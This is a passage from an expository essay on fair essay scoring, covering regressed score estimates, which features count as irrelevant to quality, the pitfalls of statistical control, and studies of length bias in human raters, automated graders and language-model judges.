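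But the formula makes the estimates more accurate on average by systematically underrating the best writers in the weaker school. An essay there with a true score of 5 would average 5 over many raw scorings, but its Kelley estimates would average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3, or 4.4. The estimates for an equally good essay from the other school would average 4.7. Classical test theory assumes that each person's errors average zero, and these errors don't. *Regressed Score Estimates* (Brennan, 2022) discusses inconsistencies of this sort between the formula's assumptions and classical test theory.

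It is also unclear which group's average to use. If the student at the first school belongs to a debating club whose members average 5, using that average with the same reliability would raise her estimate from 3.7 to 4.3, even though her essay is unchanged. We can't say that either number is the score her essay deserves, because each is a reasonable estimate based on different information about other people.

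The best response is usually to score the essay again, because the estimate depends less on the school's average when the score is more reliable. The gap between the two schools' estimates is (1 − r) times the difference between their averages. If the errors are independent, averaging two scorings raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, which reduces the gap from 0.3 to 0.18 of that difference. Averaging four reduces it to about 0.1.

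### Whether a proxy can be fair evidence

A grader can't avoid using proxies. E-rater treats a passage that looks like support for a main point as a sign of good organisation, and human raters rely on signs too. So the principle that a score should depend on quality alone has to allow graders to use other things as evidence of quality. But a school's average is also evidence of quality, and using it seemed unfair.

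One difference between the passage and her classmates' scores is that the passage belongs to the student's own essay. A student who supports her main point will usually produce passages that look like support, but she can do very little about those scores. Even so, a proxy in the text can be unfair, because some good essays lack the usual signs and their writers lose marks if the grader looks no further. The examiner who was ready to guess a mark without reading a word was relying on a proxy alone. An examiner who forms the same first impression and then reads the essay may discover that the impression was wrong.

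Facts about a group can help decide which essays to recheck. A testing organisation might notice that an essay's score is far from what its school usually gets and send the essay to a second rater, who doesn't know why it was chosen. The new score would still depend on what the student wrote. For this to be fair, the organisation would have to recheck surprisingly low scores from strong schools as well as surprisingly high ones from weak schools. Rechecking only the high scores would give good writers at weak schools extra chances to lose marks without giving anyone extra chances to gain them.

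### Admiring a demon

According to the note under the phone essay, the student worked hard and needs a scholarship. If the student did work hard, that might be weak evidence that the essay is good. Needing a scholarship isn't evidence of quality, but it might still give a kind rater a reason to award a high mark.

Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind, a term from a debate about the nature of value. One theory defines a valuable thing as one we have reasons to favour, for example by desiring or admiring it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, imagine a demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. The threat gives you a strong reason to admire the demon, but it doesn't make him admirable. In a gentler example from Lord and Sylvan, a teacher offers Jack extra credit for showing some appreciation of the *Mona Lisa*. The credit is a reason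 of the wrong kind, whereas Jane, who is enthralled by the painting's depth and symmetry, has reasons of the right kind.

It is hard to say what makes a reason the wrong kind. We can't define the right reasons as those that come from the object itself, because the demon's readiness to punish you is a real feature of the demon. Telling raters to consider only what is on the page has the same problem, since the student's note is on the page.

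Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer another suggestion, although they end up doubting that it works in every case. A reason of the right kind must also be something *for which* you admire the thing. You can admire a person for her courage, and a rater can think well of an essay for its clear position or sensible order. The rater may give the essay a 5 because the student needs a scholarship, but it would be odd to think it a better essay for that reason. This test also allows for differences between tasks. If the assignment were to write a letter applying for a scholarship, the student's need could be part of what made the letter good.

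The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Derek Parfit would instead say that the demon's threat gives you a reason to *want* to admire him, or to try to, but no reason to admire him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree, because the demon rewards the admiration and not the wanting. The dispute makes little difference to essay scoring. Awarding a mark is an action, and kindness can be a reason for an action. But both sides can agree that kindness has no bearing on whether the essay is good, and people will read the mark as a measure of how good it is. Whether such notes influence automated graders has to be tested by experiment.

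Teachers do face pleas of this kind. *How Teachers Approach Grading, in Charts* (Heubeck, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 759 American schoolteachers. In the previous two years, 44% had changed a grade, most often upward. Many were correcting calculation errors, but requests from administrators, parents and students also led to changes.

If a teacher raises one student's mark because she asked, the students who didn't ask have a complaint. Raising everyone's mark by the same amount removes that complaint, but the marks can still mislead. Finefter-Rosenbluh and Levinson (2015) argue in *What Is Wrong With Grade Inflation (if Anything)?* that students may come to believe they are better prepared than they are. Raising marks unevenly does both kinds of harm. They cite a Swedish study in which a boy of average prior achievement who moved from a public to an independent school rose about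 15% in the grade distribution. They also interviewed a teacher who said that parents who pay for a school feel entitled to A's. Students whose parents can't pay then compete against those grades.

### Extra time and extra marks

Scoring essays on quality alone can seem harsh to students with disabilities. For example, a student with a painful hand condition might finish only half of her planned essay in 40 minutes. Her argument stops in the middle, and a rater gives the essay a 3. That score may describe the text fairly but is a poor measure of how well she can write.

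Giving her more time changes the conditions in which she writes, but the rater can still score the finished essay like any other, so extra time is compatible with the rule. Whether it is appropriate depends on what the test is for. In a test of how well people can argue in writing, slow handwriting is an obstacle, but a test for reporters who have to file a story within the hour might reasonably include speed. Whether other kinds of help are appropriate also depends on the test's purpose. If someone takes dictation for the student and chooses the spellings, the essay is still evidence of her reasoning but not of her spelling.

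Extra time lets each student with this condition show what she can do. If the organisation instead added a point to the score of every such student, it would be using group membership to guess the quality of an essay that nobody has read, much as Kelley's formula does. The guess would be too high for some students and too low for others.

*Grading (Anxious and Silent) Participation* describes a similar change that Norlock made to her philosophy courses. Students with severe social anxiety were losing participation marks for silence they couldn't control, even when they had read everything carefully. Norlock began asking every student to bring a written question about a passage in the reading, and she graded the questions so that marks would reflect learning instead of speaking. She reports that students also spoke more.

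None of this removes the effects of talent, because talented students tend to do better work and so get better grades. Cahn lists "innate capacities" among the things that shouldn't influence a grade, along with race, dress and personality. Presumably he means that a grader shouldn't add or subtract anything for the talent itself.

### Essays written with AI

The opposite problem arises when the text is better than the student's own writing. An essay written by a language model, much like a memorised model answer, may deserve a 5, but that score is no evidence that the student who handed it in can write at that level.

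Giving the essay a 1 as a penalty would misreport the quality of the text, and quite possibly the ability of the student, who might have written a decent 4 unaided. It would be more accurate to give no score, ask for another essay written under supervision, and deal with any dishonesty separately.

Most students who use AI don't have it write everything, so the problem depends on which parts it did. If a student wrote the phone essay and a program corrected the grammar, we learn little about her from the grammar but still learn something from her choice of reasons. With an analytic rubric, a teacher could withhold the grammar score and keep the others. If the program suggested the reasons and the student wrote the sentences, the teacher could withhold the score for reasons and keep the grammar score. Some teachers may want to measure how well a student can write *with* AI, and then the help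 is part of the task.

This approach needs students to be honest about the help they had, and readers tend to penalise that honesty. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that disclosing AI help lowered the average quality ratings of argumentative essays and stories, especially when the AI had generated new content. For *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article and varied the accompanying statement about AI use. Both people and language models rated the article lower when the statement disclosed AI help.

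Since the article was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. The raters may have been judging the writer, or they may have assumed that anything involving AI must be worse. Either way, a student who hides AI help avoids the penalty. One remedy is to give the disclosure to whoever has to draw conclusions about the student, but not to whoever scores the essay.

In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1979) distinguished whether a test adequately measures some characteristic from whether people should use it for a particular purpose. Scientific evidence can answer the first question, but the second is partly ethical and depends on the likely social consequences, which for essay scores include their effects on teaching. Messick thought the questions were connected, because a college can't decide whether a score is relevant to admission without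 knowing what it measures.

A college that asks applicants to write an essay at home could be wrong to rely on the scores even if raters scored the essays very accurately, because it would partly be selecting people for their willingness to use AI. Kelley's estimates could also be unacceptable as a basis for admission, even if they were more accurate on average than the raw scores, because they would hold applicants back for having weaker classmates.

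Supervised writing would make it safer to draw conclusions about the applicants, but Nguyen objects that students find it hard to be creative or reflect on their values while sitting in a testing centre under a camera. Supervision is probably still worthwhile for an admission test, in which strangers compete for places. In a first-year seminar meant mainly to get students interested in great books, a teacher might reasonably accept less certainty about who wrote what.

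## What makes a feature irrelevant

Longer essays tend to be better, and so do essays that answer an objection, but most people would give credit only for answering the objection. The difference must lie in why each feature is associated with quality.

### Four relations to quality

Dealing fairly with the best case against one's view is part of what makes an argumentative essay good. A clear position and a sensible order are also part of its quality, at least under a rubric like the one for PERSUADE.

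Length is usually a consequence of quality. A student who explains several reasons needs more words than a student who only asserts one. But adding words without developing the reasons doesn't improve the argument.

Dialect can correlate with quality because schooling affects both. Some schools teach students formal English and how to build an argument. Students who have had little of either kind of teaching may write as they speak at home and leave gaps in their reasoning. Across thousands of essays, dialect would then correlate with weak argument, although neither causes the other and plenty of students argue well in dialect. Statisticians call a common cause like schooling a confounder.

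A plea to the grader might be correlated with poor quality if students who suspect that their essays are poor plead more often. A rater could then treat a plea as evidence of a poor essay, but the plea itself wouldn't make the essay any worse.

A diagram with arrows from causes to effects can show all these relationships. The box for quality contains its parts, which are position, evidence, order, and answers to objections. An arrow runs from quality to length, and schooling has one arrow to quality and another to dialect. The plea is not connected to any of these. With a sound grader, the only arrow to the score comes from quality, which is close to how the psychologist Denny Borsboom defines a valid test. With a biased grader, the score has another arrow leading to it, perhaps from length or from the plea.

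In one version of the phone essay, the note about the scholarship changes only the plea, so the score should stay at 4. In another, the new paragraph about parents and emergencies answers an objection, which is part of writing quality, but it also makes the essay longer. If the score rises, it should rise because of the answer, not the added length.

The other changes are harder to classify. Repeating a paragraph adds length without the development that normally causes it, but it also spoils the order, which is relevant to quality. That version should therefore score slightly lower than the original, and a grader that gives both the same score may be rewarding length. Removing the hedges changes the tone, which is probably irrelevant, but also the fit between claims and evidence, which is relevant. Formality is relevant if the task calls for formal English; otherwise it is irrelevant, like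 dialect.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

The diagram suggests a criterion. A feature is irrelevant if changing it alone leaves quality unchanged, and a sound grader then gives both versions the same score. Write e(z) for an essay in which feature Z has the value z (say, "no plea") and e(z′) for the same essay with another value ("plea"). Let Q be quality and S the score. Then Z is irrelevant if, for every essay and every pair of values,

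Q(e(z)) = Q(e(z′))

and for every irrelevant feature a sound grader has

S(e(z)) = S(e(z′))

The condition on the score comes from machine learning. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a program "counterfactually invariant" to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the program's prediction and X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z. They wanted to formalize the check programmers do when they change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and see whether the program still rates it equally positive. If a language model gives different scores on different runs, it is fairer to compare its average score for each version of the text.

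Length is irrelevant by this criterion, even though someone who knew only the word counts of two essays could pick the better one more often than not. That guess is only as reliable as the association between length and quality, and such associations can change. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether Amazon shoppers would find a review helpful, using data they had arranged so that only 30% of the positive reviews counted as helpful. When they tested it on data in which 80% of the positive reviews counted as helpful, it did worse than chance. Students can also change an association by padding their essays once they hear that longer essays score higher.

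Probably no working grader strictly meets the standard. E-rater estimates development from the average length of certain passages, and a student can lengthen those passages without developing the ideas in them. So it makes more sense to treat soundness as a matter of degree. A proxy is safer the harder it is to change without also changing the quality of the writing.

A grader that gives every essay a 3 also meets the condition, because no irrelevant feature affects its score, but it is useless. When Veitch and colleagues pushed one of their models too hard towards invariance, it began to return the same answer for every text. A sound grader must also change its score when quality changes, as it should for the paragraph on emergencies.

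For essay scoring, Z should be a feature of the text that can change while the argument stays the same, such as dialect, rather than a fact about the writer. Veitch and colleagues imagine a very enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful to shoppers. If Z is the reviewer's enthusiasm, changing it also changes the detail, so an invariant program has to ignore both. Similarly, if Z is a student's schooling, an invariant grader would have to ignore everything schooling improves, including much of the argument.

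### Features that are hard to change alone

Some features of an essay are hard to change without changing others. Answering an objection makes the essay longer unless the student cuts something else, and any added words will be either new content or padding. An experimenter can vary the length while keeping the same points by making the sentences wordier or more concise, but many readers count wordiness as a fault. Confidence is a little easier to change on its own. Deleting "I'm no expert, but" makes the student sound surer of herself without changing any claim about phones.

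Researchers often ask a language model to make the change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did this to find out what reward models respond to, asking for rewrites that changed one attribute and nothing else. The rewrites tended to correct typos as well, and could alter tone or length, so a difference in reward might come from any of these. Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. Some of the rewrites no longer made sense. For example, one film reviewer had written that they were being kind by giving the worst movie a 2 instead of a 1, and the rewrite meant to make the review positive called it the best movie but kept the score of 2.

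Reber and colleagues add that the instruction itself can be ambiguous. "Make this more helpful" might mean adding information or only explaining what is there, and these changes could affect the score differently. "Make this more confident" could likewise mean a firmer tone or bolder claims. An experimenter has to specify which change she means and then read the rewrites to check that they made it.

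Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on how much it changes. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered random characters in 545 short answers to a test of skills such as teamwork. Their program, which uses language models, gave the original answers an average of 3.11 out of 5. The average fell to 2.98 with 30% of the characters altered and to 1.70 with 50% altered. At 50%, the answers were close to random strings and had lost their meaning as well as their spelling, so the fall doesn't show that the program penalises bad spelling.

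In extreme cases, two features are so closely bound that it is unclear what changing one alone would mean. Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, give the example of third and fourth graders who differ in basketball ability. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the two groups would still differ if they were the same age, because age is so much a part of being in fourth grade. It would be similarly odd to ask how good a fully developed argument about phones would be if it were ten words long.

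### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

Without counterfactual pairs, researchers have to work with the essays students wrote, and they usually begin with correlations. Suppose length correlates 0.7 with quality, entirely because developed arguments take more words. A perfect grader's scores would equal each essay's quality, so they would also correlate 0.7 with length. A grader that just counted words, with some random error, could have the same correlation. So the correlation can't distinguish a perfect grader from one that only counts words.

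Suppose somebody sees the 0.7 and decides to remove the influence of length. The standard method is to predict each score from length and keep only the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If quality Q and length L both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives

adjusted score = Q − 0.7L

which has a variance of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The adjustment has discarded 49% of the variance, and because the grader was perfect, all of that was real differences in quality.

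Adjusting for length can misrank individual essays. Suppose one essay is 1 standard deviation above average in quality and 1.5 above average in length. Its adjusted score is 1 − 1.05, or −0.05. A weaker essay that is only 0.2 above average in quality and 1 below average in length gets 0.2 + 0.7, or 0.9. The adjustment puts the better essay below average and gives the weaker one nearly the score the better one deserved.

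Miller and Chapman quote a joke example of the same mistake from a statistics textbook by Cohen and Cohen, in which the Himalayas are no higher on average than the Catskills, a modest range in New York State, after adjusting for atmospheric pressure. Pressure falls because altitude rises, so removing the differences in pressure removes the differences in height. Similarly, developing an argument makes an essay longer, so adjusting for length removes differences in development. More generally, *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that controlling for the wrong variable can leave an estimate more biased than controlling for nothing.

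Veitch and colleagues show that the pattern a fair grader's scores should have depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a review and vote on whether it was helpful, an invariant program's predictions should, under certain conditions, be unrelated to the irrelevant feature. When the label causes the text, as when a product's category determines what reviewers write about, the predictions should be unrelated to the feature only among texts with the same label. In an experiment of the second kind, training a model towards the first pattern made it *more* sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore. Both results also assume that the parts of the text the feature doesn't affect are statistically independent of it. When they aren't, Veitch and colleagues say, their method discards more information than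 necessary. This warning applies to essay length, because long essays usually have better arguments.

### When human scores stand in for quality

A more careful researcher might compare essays of equal quality. If the longer ones still score higher, the grader must be rewarding length or something correlated with it. This reasoning is valid, but nobody can observe quality directly, so researchers usually substitute human scores, which contain error.

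If human scores have a reliability of 0.7, close to the agreement between the PERSUADE raters, their correlation with quality is √0.7, or about 0.837. If the correlation between quality and length is also 0.7, and the raters' errors are unrelated to length, then the correlation between human scores and length is 0.7 × 0.837, or about 0.586.

Now take the perfect grader again and use regression to predict its scores G from the human scores H and length L together. With everything in standard deviations, the coefficient for length is

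b = (r(G,L) − r(G,H) × r(H,L)) / (1 − r(H,L)²)

where r is the correlation between the two variables in brackets. Putting in the numbers gives

b = (0.7 − 0.837 × 0.586) / (1 − 0.586²) = 0.21 / 0.657 ≈ 0.32

Among essays with the same human score, each additional standard deviation of length seems to add about a third of a standard deviation to the grader's score, even though the grader does not use length.

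Kelley's formula helps explain this. Suppose a long essay and a short one both got a 4 from the human rater, and long essays average 5 while short ones average 3. With a reliability of 0.7 in each group, the formula gives estimated true scores of 4.3 for the long essay and 3.7 for the short one. The perfect grader's scores reflect this real difference in quality, which the human rater's errors have hidden, and in the regression it appears as an effect of length.

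The problem is an old one. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance variables and the ex post facto design*, discussed attempts to equalise groups that already differ, and credited this "undercorrection" to Kahneman (1965), who in turn traced it to Thorndike in 1942. Kahneman separated two cases. If the groups don't differ much on the controlled variable, errors in measuring it make the adjustment less effective but don't bias the comparison in either direction. If they differ a lot, they do. The same holds here, because the general formula for the coefficient is

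b = r(1 − α) / (1 − αr²)

where r is the correlation between length and quality and α is the reliability of the human scores. It is zero if length and quality are unrelated or if the human scores are free of error, but not otherwise. Averaging two human scores brings b down to 0.21, and averaging four brings it down to 0.12.

Pairing essays instead of using regression doesn't avoid the problem. Breaugh and Arnold drew on Meehl's work and used simulations to study matching in *Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design*. One limitation they describe is that the members of a pair regress towards different averages, as the two essays with a human score of 4 do. Another is "systematic unmatching", in which making groups alike in one respect makes them differ in another. For example, if we pair strong and weak essays of equal length, the weak ones will be unusually long for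 weak essays, and many may be long because they are repetitive.

More essays don't help either. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, ice cream sales seemed to make a separate contribution to deaths. A larger sample makes this error more certain, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 26,000 essays, about the size of PERSUADE, the spurious 0.32 would be more than 80 standard errors from zero.

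Westfall and Yarkoni recommend including the reliability in the statistical model. In the essay example, this works if the researcher knows the reliability. Dividing each correlation that involves the human scores by √0.7 turns 0.837 into 1 and 0.586 into 0.7, and the length coefficient becomes (0.7 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.49) = 0. But a researcher who assumes the reliability is 0.8 instead still gets a coefficient of 0.15. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values when the reliability is uncertain.

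The correction also doesn't remove errors that human raters share. If they all favour long essays, their agreement looks like reliability. A grader that ignored length would then give long essays lower scores than the humans did, so it could get a negative coefficient and seem biased against them.

### The construct comes first

Counterfactual pairs avoid the noisy measure of quality. A researcher can compare the phone essay's scores with and without the note to the grader, even without knowing whether the essay deserves a 4 or a 5. But the researcher still has to judge that the note leaves quality unchanged, which no experiment on the grader can establish.

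Whether a scoring program should ignore spelling depends on the construct, meaning what the test is intended to measure. Walsh and Ivan's test describes situations, such as two friends who clash while leading a group project, and asks students how the people involved could work together better. The program gave almost the same average score when 30% of the characters in the answers were wrong. Walsh and Ivan consider this a success because students can then answer without worrying about spelling. In a test of written English, the same behaviour would be a serious fault.

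The maker of a test therefore has to define what counts as quality. For the phone essay, this means deciding whether the argument must be in formal English, whether claims that go beyond the evidence should lose marks, and whether there is a word limit. If the limit is 300 words, keeping to it could be part of doing the task well, and a grader would be right to consider whether an essay exceeds it.

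The maker should decide this before anyone runs the statistics, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a convenient answer. In the example above, the same perfect grader has a length coefficient of 0.7 with no control for quality, 0.32 with one human score as the control, and zero with the right correction for reliability. A critic could quote 0.7, while the company selling the grader could quote zero. If a grader really did reward padding, the company could also claim that length had always been part of the construct, unless it had already said otherwise in writing.

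## Essay length

A student can make an essay longer by saying more (development) or by using more words to say the same thing (padding). A rough way to tell the two apart is to delete the extra words and see what the reader loses. In the phone essay, deleting the paragraph on parents and emergencies would remove the answer to an objection, but the reader would lose nothing if the second copy of the paragraph on distraction were deleted.

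Some additions are harder to classify. If the student adds that a friend checks his phone forty times a day, the example gives no new reason for a ban, but it may make the point about distraction clearer or more believable. A conclusion that restates the thesis seems to fail the deletion test, yet many teachers ask for one.

In most argumentative tasks, the score should rise with development, which is part of quality, but word count should not affect it separately. Padding should lower the score only if it harms something in the rubric, such as the order of ideas. Some tests, however, have good reasons to count length itself. In a timed foreign-language test, for example, writing a lot in half an hour is evidence of fluency, which the test may be meant to measure.

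Other tasks reward brevity. Readers expect an e-mail to get to the point, and a summary should be shorter than the original. O'Brien, in *Applying the ‘Write Short’ Concept in a University Degree Assessment Strategy*, argues for shorter university assignments because being concise takes time and skill. If the phone essay were an e-mail to the head teacher, a version that gave the three reasons in 120 words could deserve a higher score than one that took 400. A grader that had learned from school essays to prefer longer texts would wrongly give the 400-word version the higher score.

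### Perelman and the SAT essay

In March 2005, the SAT added a 25-minute essay scored by human raters. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, soon became its best-known critic. Salon (2005) reported that he had reviewed more than 50 sample essays released by the College Board, which runs the test, and found a striking correlation between length and score. In the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT*, Perelman wrote that he could guess a sample's score from its length, even from across a room. He thought the test was teaching students to be wordy.

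His samples included the essays used to train raters, which are usually clear examples of each score, so the correlation may be weaker in ordinary essays. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis in which word count explained 39% of the variation in SAT essay scores, a correlation of about 0.62. The analysts defended the scores on the grounds that an argument needs a certain length to develop.

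Perelman later compared tests with different time limits in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Length predicted 40–60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes (a correlation of roughly 0.63–0.77), about 20% when they had an hour (roughly 0.45), and 10% or less when they had 72 hours (at most roughly 0.32). For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it predicted only 1.7% (roughly 0.13).

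Perelman blames the artificial task of writing quickly about something students have never considered. Students differ greatly in how much they can produce under these conditions, and he thinks length then becomes the main influence on the score. But his figures come from different tests and students, including his own at MIT, so time may not be the only cause. Word limits probably matter too. If nearly everyone writes about 1,250 words, length can't explain much of the variation in scores, even if readers strongly prefer long essays.

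### Whether trained raters overvalue length

Fleckenstein and colleagues examined whether raters reward length beyond what it indicates about the writer. They used 2,389 essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to discuss whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained ETS raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's English proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's opinion of their own writing.

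Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. More proficient students wrote longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36, so length reflected much more than proficiency.

Fleckenstein and colleagues say this could be a sign of bias. However, none of their proficiency measures captures how well a student developed the argument in this essay. Two students with equally good English may have different numbers of ideas about teachers, and the one with more ideas will probably write more and deserve a higher score. So the extra 24 percentage points could come from development, bias, or both. Errors in measuring proficiency could also make length look more important than it is.

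Their second study was an experiment with 84 trainee teachers, who each scored nine essays from a set of 45. The researchers chose the essays so that the short, medium and long ones had the same mix of expert scores (2, 3 and 4). The trainees favored shorter essays more than the experts had, giving the short ones an average of 3.11, the medium ones 2.78 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was widest for weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

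Either the trainees penalised length or the experts had rewarded it. Fleckenstein and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters. They suggest that the trainees saw writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and long texts contain more mistakes. But they also cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did, so experience may not remove a preference for long essays.

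Random errors in the expert scores are unlikely to explain the result. In the pool the researchers chose from, long essays had an average expert score of about 3.5 and short ones about 2.7. By Kelley's reasoning, a long essay that the experts scored 2 is more likely than a short one to have deserved a higher score, so the trainees should have scored the long essays higher. The two groups therefore seem to weigh length, or something associated with it, differently. Only 15 of the 195 essays with a 2 were long, however, and those may have been unusually rambling or full of errors. The experiment can't show whose scores were closer to the essays' real quality.

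A study of primary school writing, also cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues, offers some evidence that development explains part of the association between length and scores. Length correlated 0.62 with both overall quality and content scores, but only 0.09 with grammar and spelling scores. If raters had simply been impressed by long texts, a halo effect might have raised the grammar and spelling scores too.

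### Adding words without adding ideas

Programs trained on human scores can learn the raters' preference for length and can also exaggerate it. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence from an American national writing test that standard versions of e-rater gave length more weight than human raters did.

E-rater's scores are related to essay length partly because of its "development" feature, which Perelman complains treats length as development. He cites a 2008 study by two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, who found that this feature and the organisation feature were so closely related to word count that they could replace both with it.

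Duplicating an essay's text doubles its length without adding ideas, so it can test whether a grader rewards padding. Walsh and Ivan report that Ravindran and Choi (2025) tried this on a grader built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. The average score rose by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, almost a fifth of the range. This is much stronger evidence of a fault than a correlation between score and length, because even a perfect grader's scores could correlate with length.

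The grader's training may explain the result. Students rarely submit a document that repeats the same essay, so a program trained on real essays has few examples from which to learn to tell a repeated paragraph from a new one. It can agree well with human raters on ordinary essays and still score a duplicated one very inaccurately.

Walsh and Ivan repeated the experiment with a different kind of grader, on the test of teamwork and other personal and professional skills. They chose 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the full range of scores. In their grader, language models from the GPT-5 family first identify relevant features of an answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict. A regression then combines these features into a score from 1 to 5.

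They added four kinds of text to the answers. Cohen's d in the table is the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Text added | Average length in words | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
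| A stock phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered the scores slightly. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but had practically no effect on the scores. The stock phrase "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" added only 12 words but raised the average score by 0.17 points.

Since the much longer restatement had no effect, the phrase must have helped because of its content. A respectful approach is relevant to many of the situations in the test, so the phrase is not pure padding. But a student could memorise it and use it in every answer, which would be poor evidence of the student's skills. Adding the phrase also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most.

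In another experiment, Walsh and Ivan held length constant by keeping the answers the same and matching each with a question it had not been written for. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. A grader that relied mainly on word counts could not have produced such a large fall.

They also tested whether prose quality affected the scores. Random spelling errors barely affected the scores with 30% of the characters altered, but lowered them by 0.25 standard deviations at 35% and by 0.70 at 40%. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the answers to be easier or harder to read. One answer got 4.6 both in its original form and when rewritten in very simple sentences such as "Both are right."

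Average scores rose slightly with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest rewrites to 3.22 for the hardest. However, the simplest rewrites averaged 42 words, compared with 54 for the originals, so they may have lost some content.

The test was designed not to measure sophisticated prose, and Walsh and Ivan built the grader to reward evidence of the skills instead. Their results on spelling and reading level therefore don't show that long words or complicated sentences wouldn't inflate a grader's scores on a writing test. Both authors work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, so they had an interest in finding that their grader worked well. They did report the grader's vulnerability to stock phrases, but they tested only one phrase and one grader.

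### Length in ordinary essays

Kucia and colleagues (2026) compared how closely human scores and a language model's scores followed word count in three existing collections of unaltered essays. ASAP 2.0 contains 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score. The other two collections contain essays by learners of English, with a separate score for each trait. DREsS has 8,487 essays scored for content, organisation and language, and ELLIPSE has 6,482 scored for six traits, five of which, including grammar and vocabulary, concern language.

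They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, but for length they report results only for the 70B version of Llama 3.1:

| Collection | Correlation of length with human scores | Correlation of length with model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude from the first row that the model is less sensitive to wordiness than human raters are. But there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the model's scores were just the human scores with random errors added. Its correlation with length would then be the human correlation multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. On ASAP 2.0, the model's agreement with the human scores was about 0.6, which would give

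0.71 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

The actual figure is slightly higher, at 0.47. So the model's scores may just be noisier than the human raters' scores, and no less affected by length.

Random error can't explain the other two rows, because it would lower the model's correlation below the human one. On ELLIPSE the model's correlation was nearly twice as high, although length should have little to do with grammar or vocabulary. The model's overall impression of an essay may have influenced its scores for separate traits, as Huang and colleagues' experiments on shared controls would suggest. A long, well-developed essay would then get a higher grammar score than its grammar deserved. The model may also have rewarded length directly, and these correlations can't distinguish the two explanations.

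The correlations between human scores and essay length also vary widely, from 0.18 to 0.71. Length predicts the overall quality of an argument much better than the correctness of its sentences, so a grader's correlation with length means little unless we know what the grader was asked to score.

### Longer papers and longer answers

*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scientific peer review, tested 21 language models on reviewing tasks, using 240 papers from 17 fields and their human reviews. The models tended to give longer papers higher scores, whether they received the text or images of the pages. Human reviewers' scores didn't follow the same pattern across several ranges of length.

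Gao and colleagues conclude that language models overvalue long inputs regardless of their quality. The comparison with human reviewers is useful because random errors in individual reviews tend to cancel out across many papers. But the researchers didn't lengthen any papers, and longer ones may contain more experiments or more detailed proofs. Human reviewers might also skim material that deserves credit.

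Gao and colleagues came closer to changing length alone by removing the reference lists, which shortens a paper without changing its argument. One model, DeepSeek-V3, then matched the conferences' decisions on 66% of paper pairs, compared with 57% when the references were included. The researchers suggest that shorter inputs may reduce the bias. However, there were only 96 comparisons, so the improvement was about nine pairs, and the model did worse on some other tasks without the references.

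*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested padding more directly by asking five language models which of two answers to the same question was better, with a tie allowed. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. Soumik measured bias as the proportion of these pairs in which a model chose the longer answer minus the proportion in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias towards longer answers, at +0.44, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, at −0.12.

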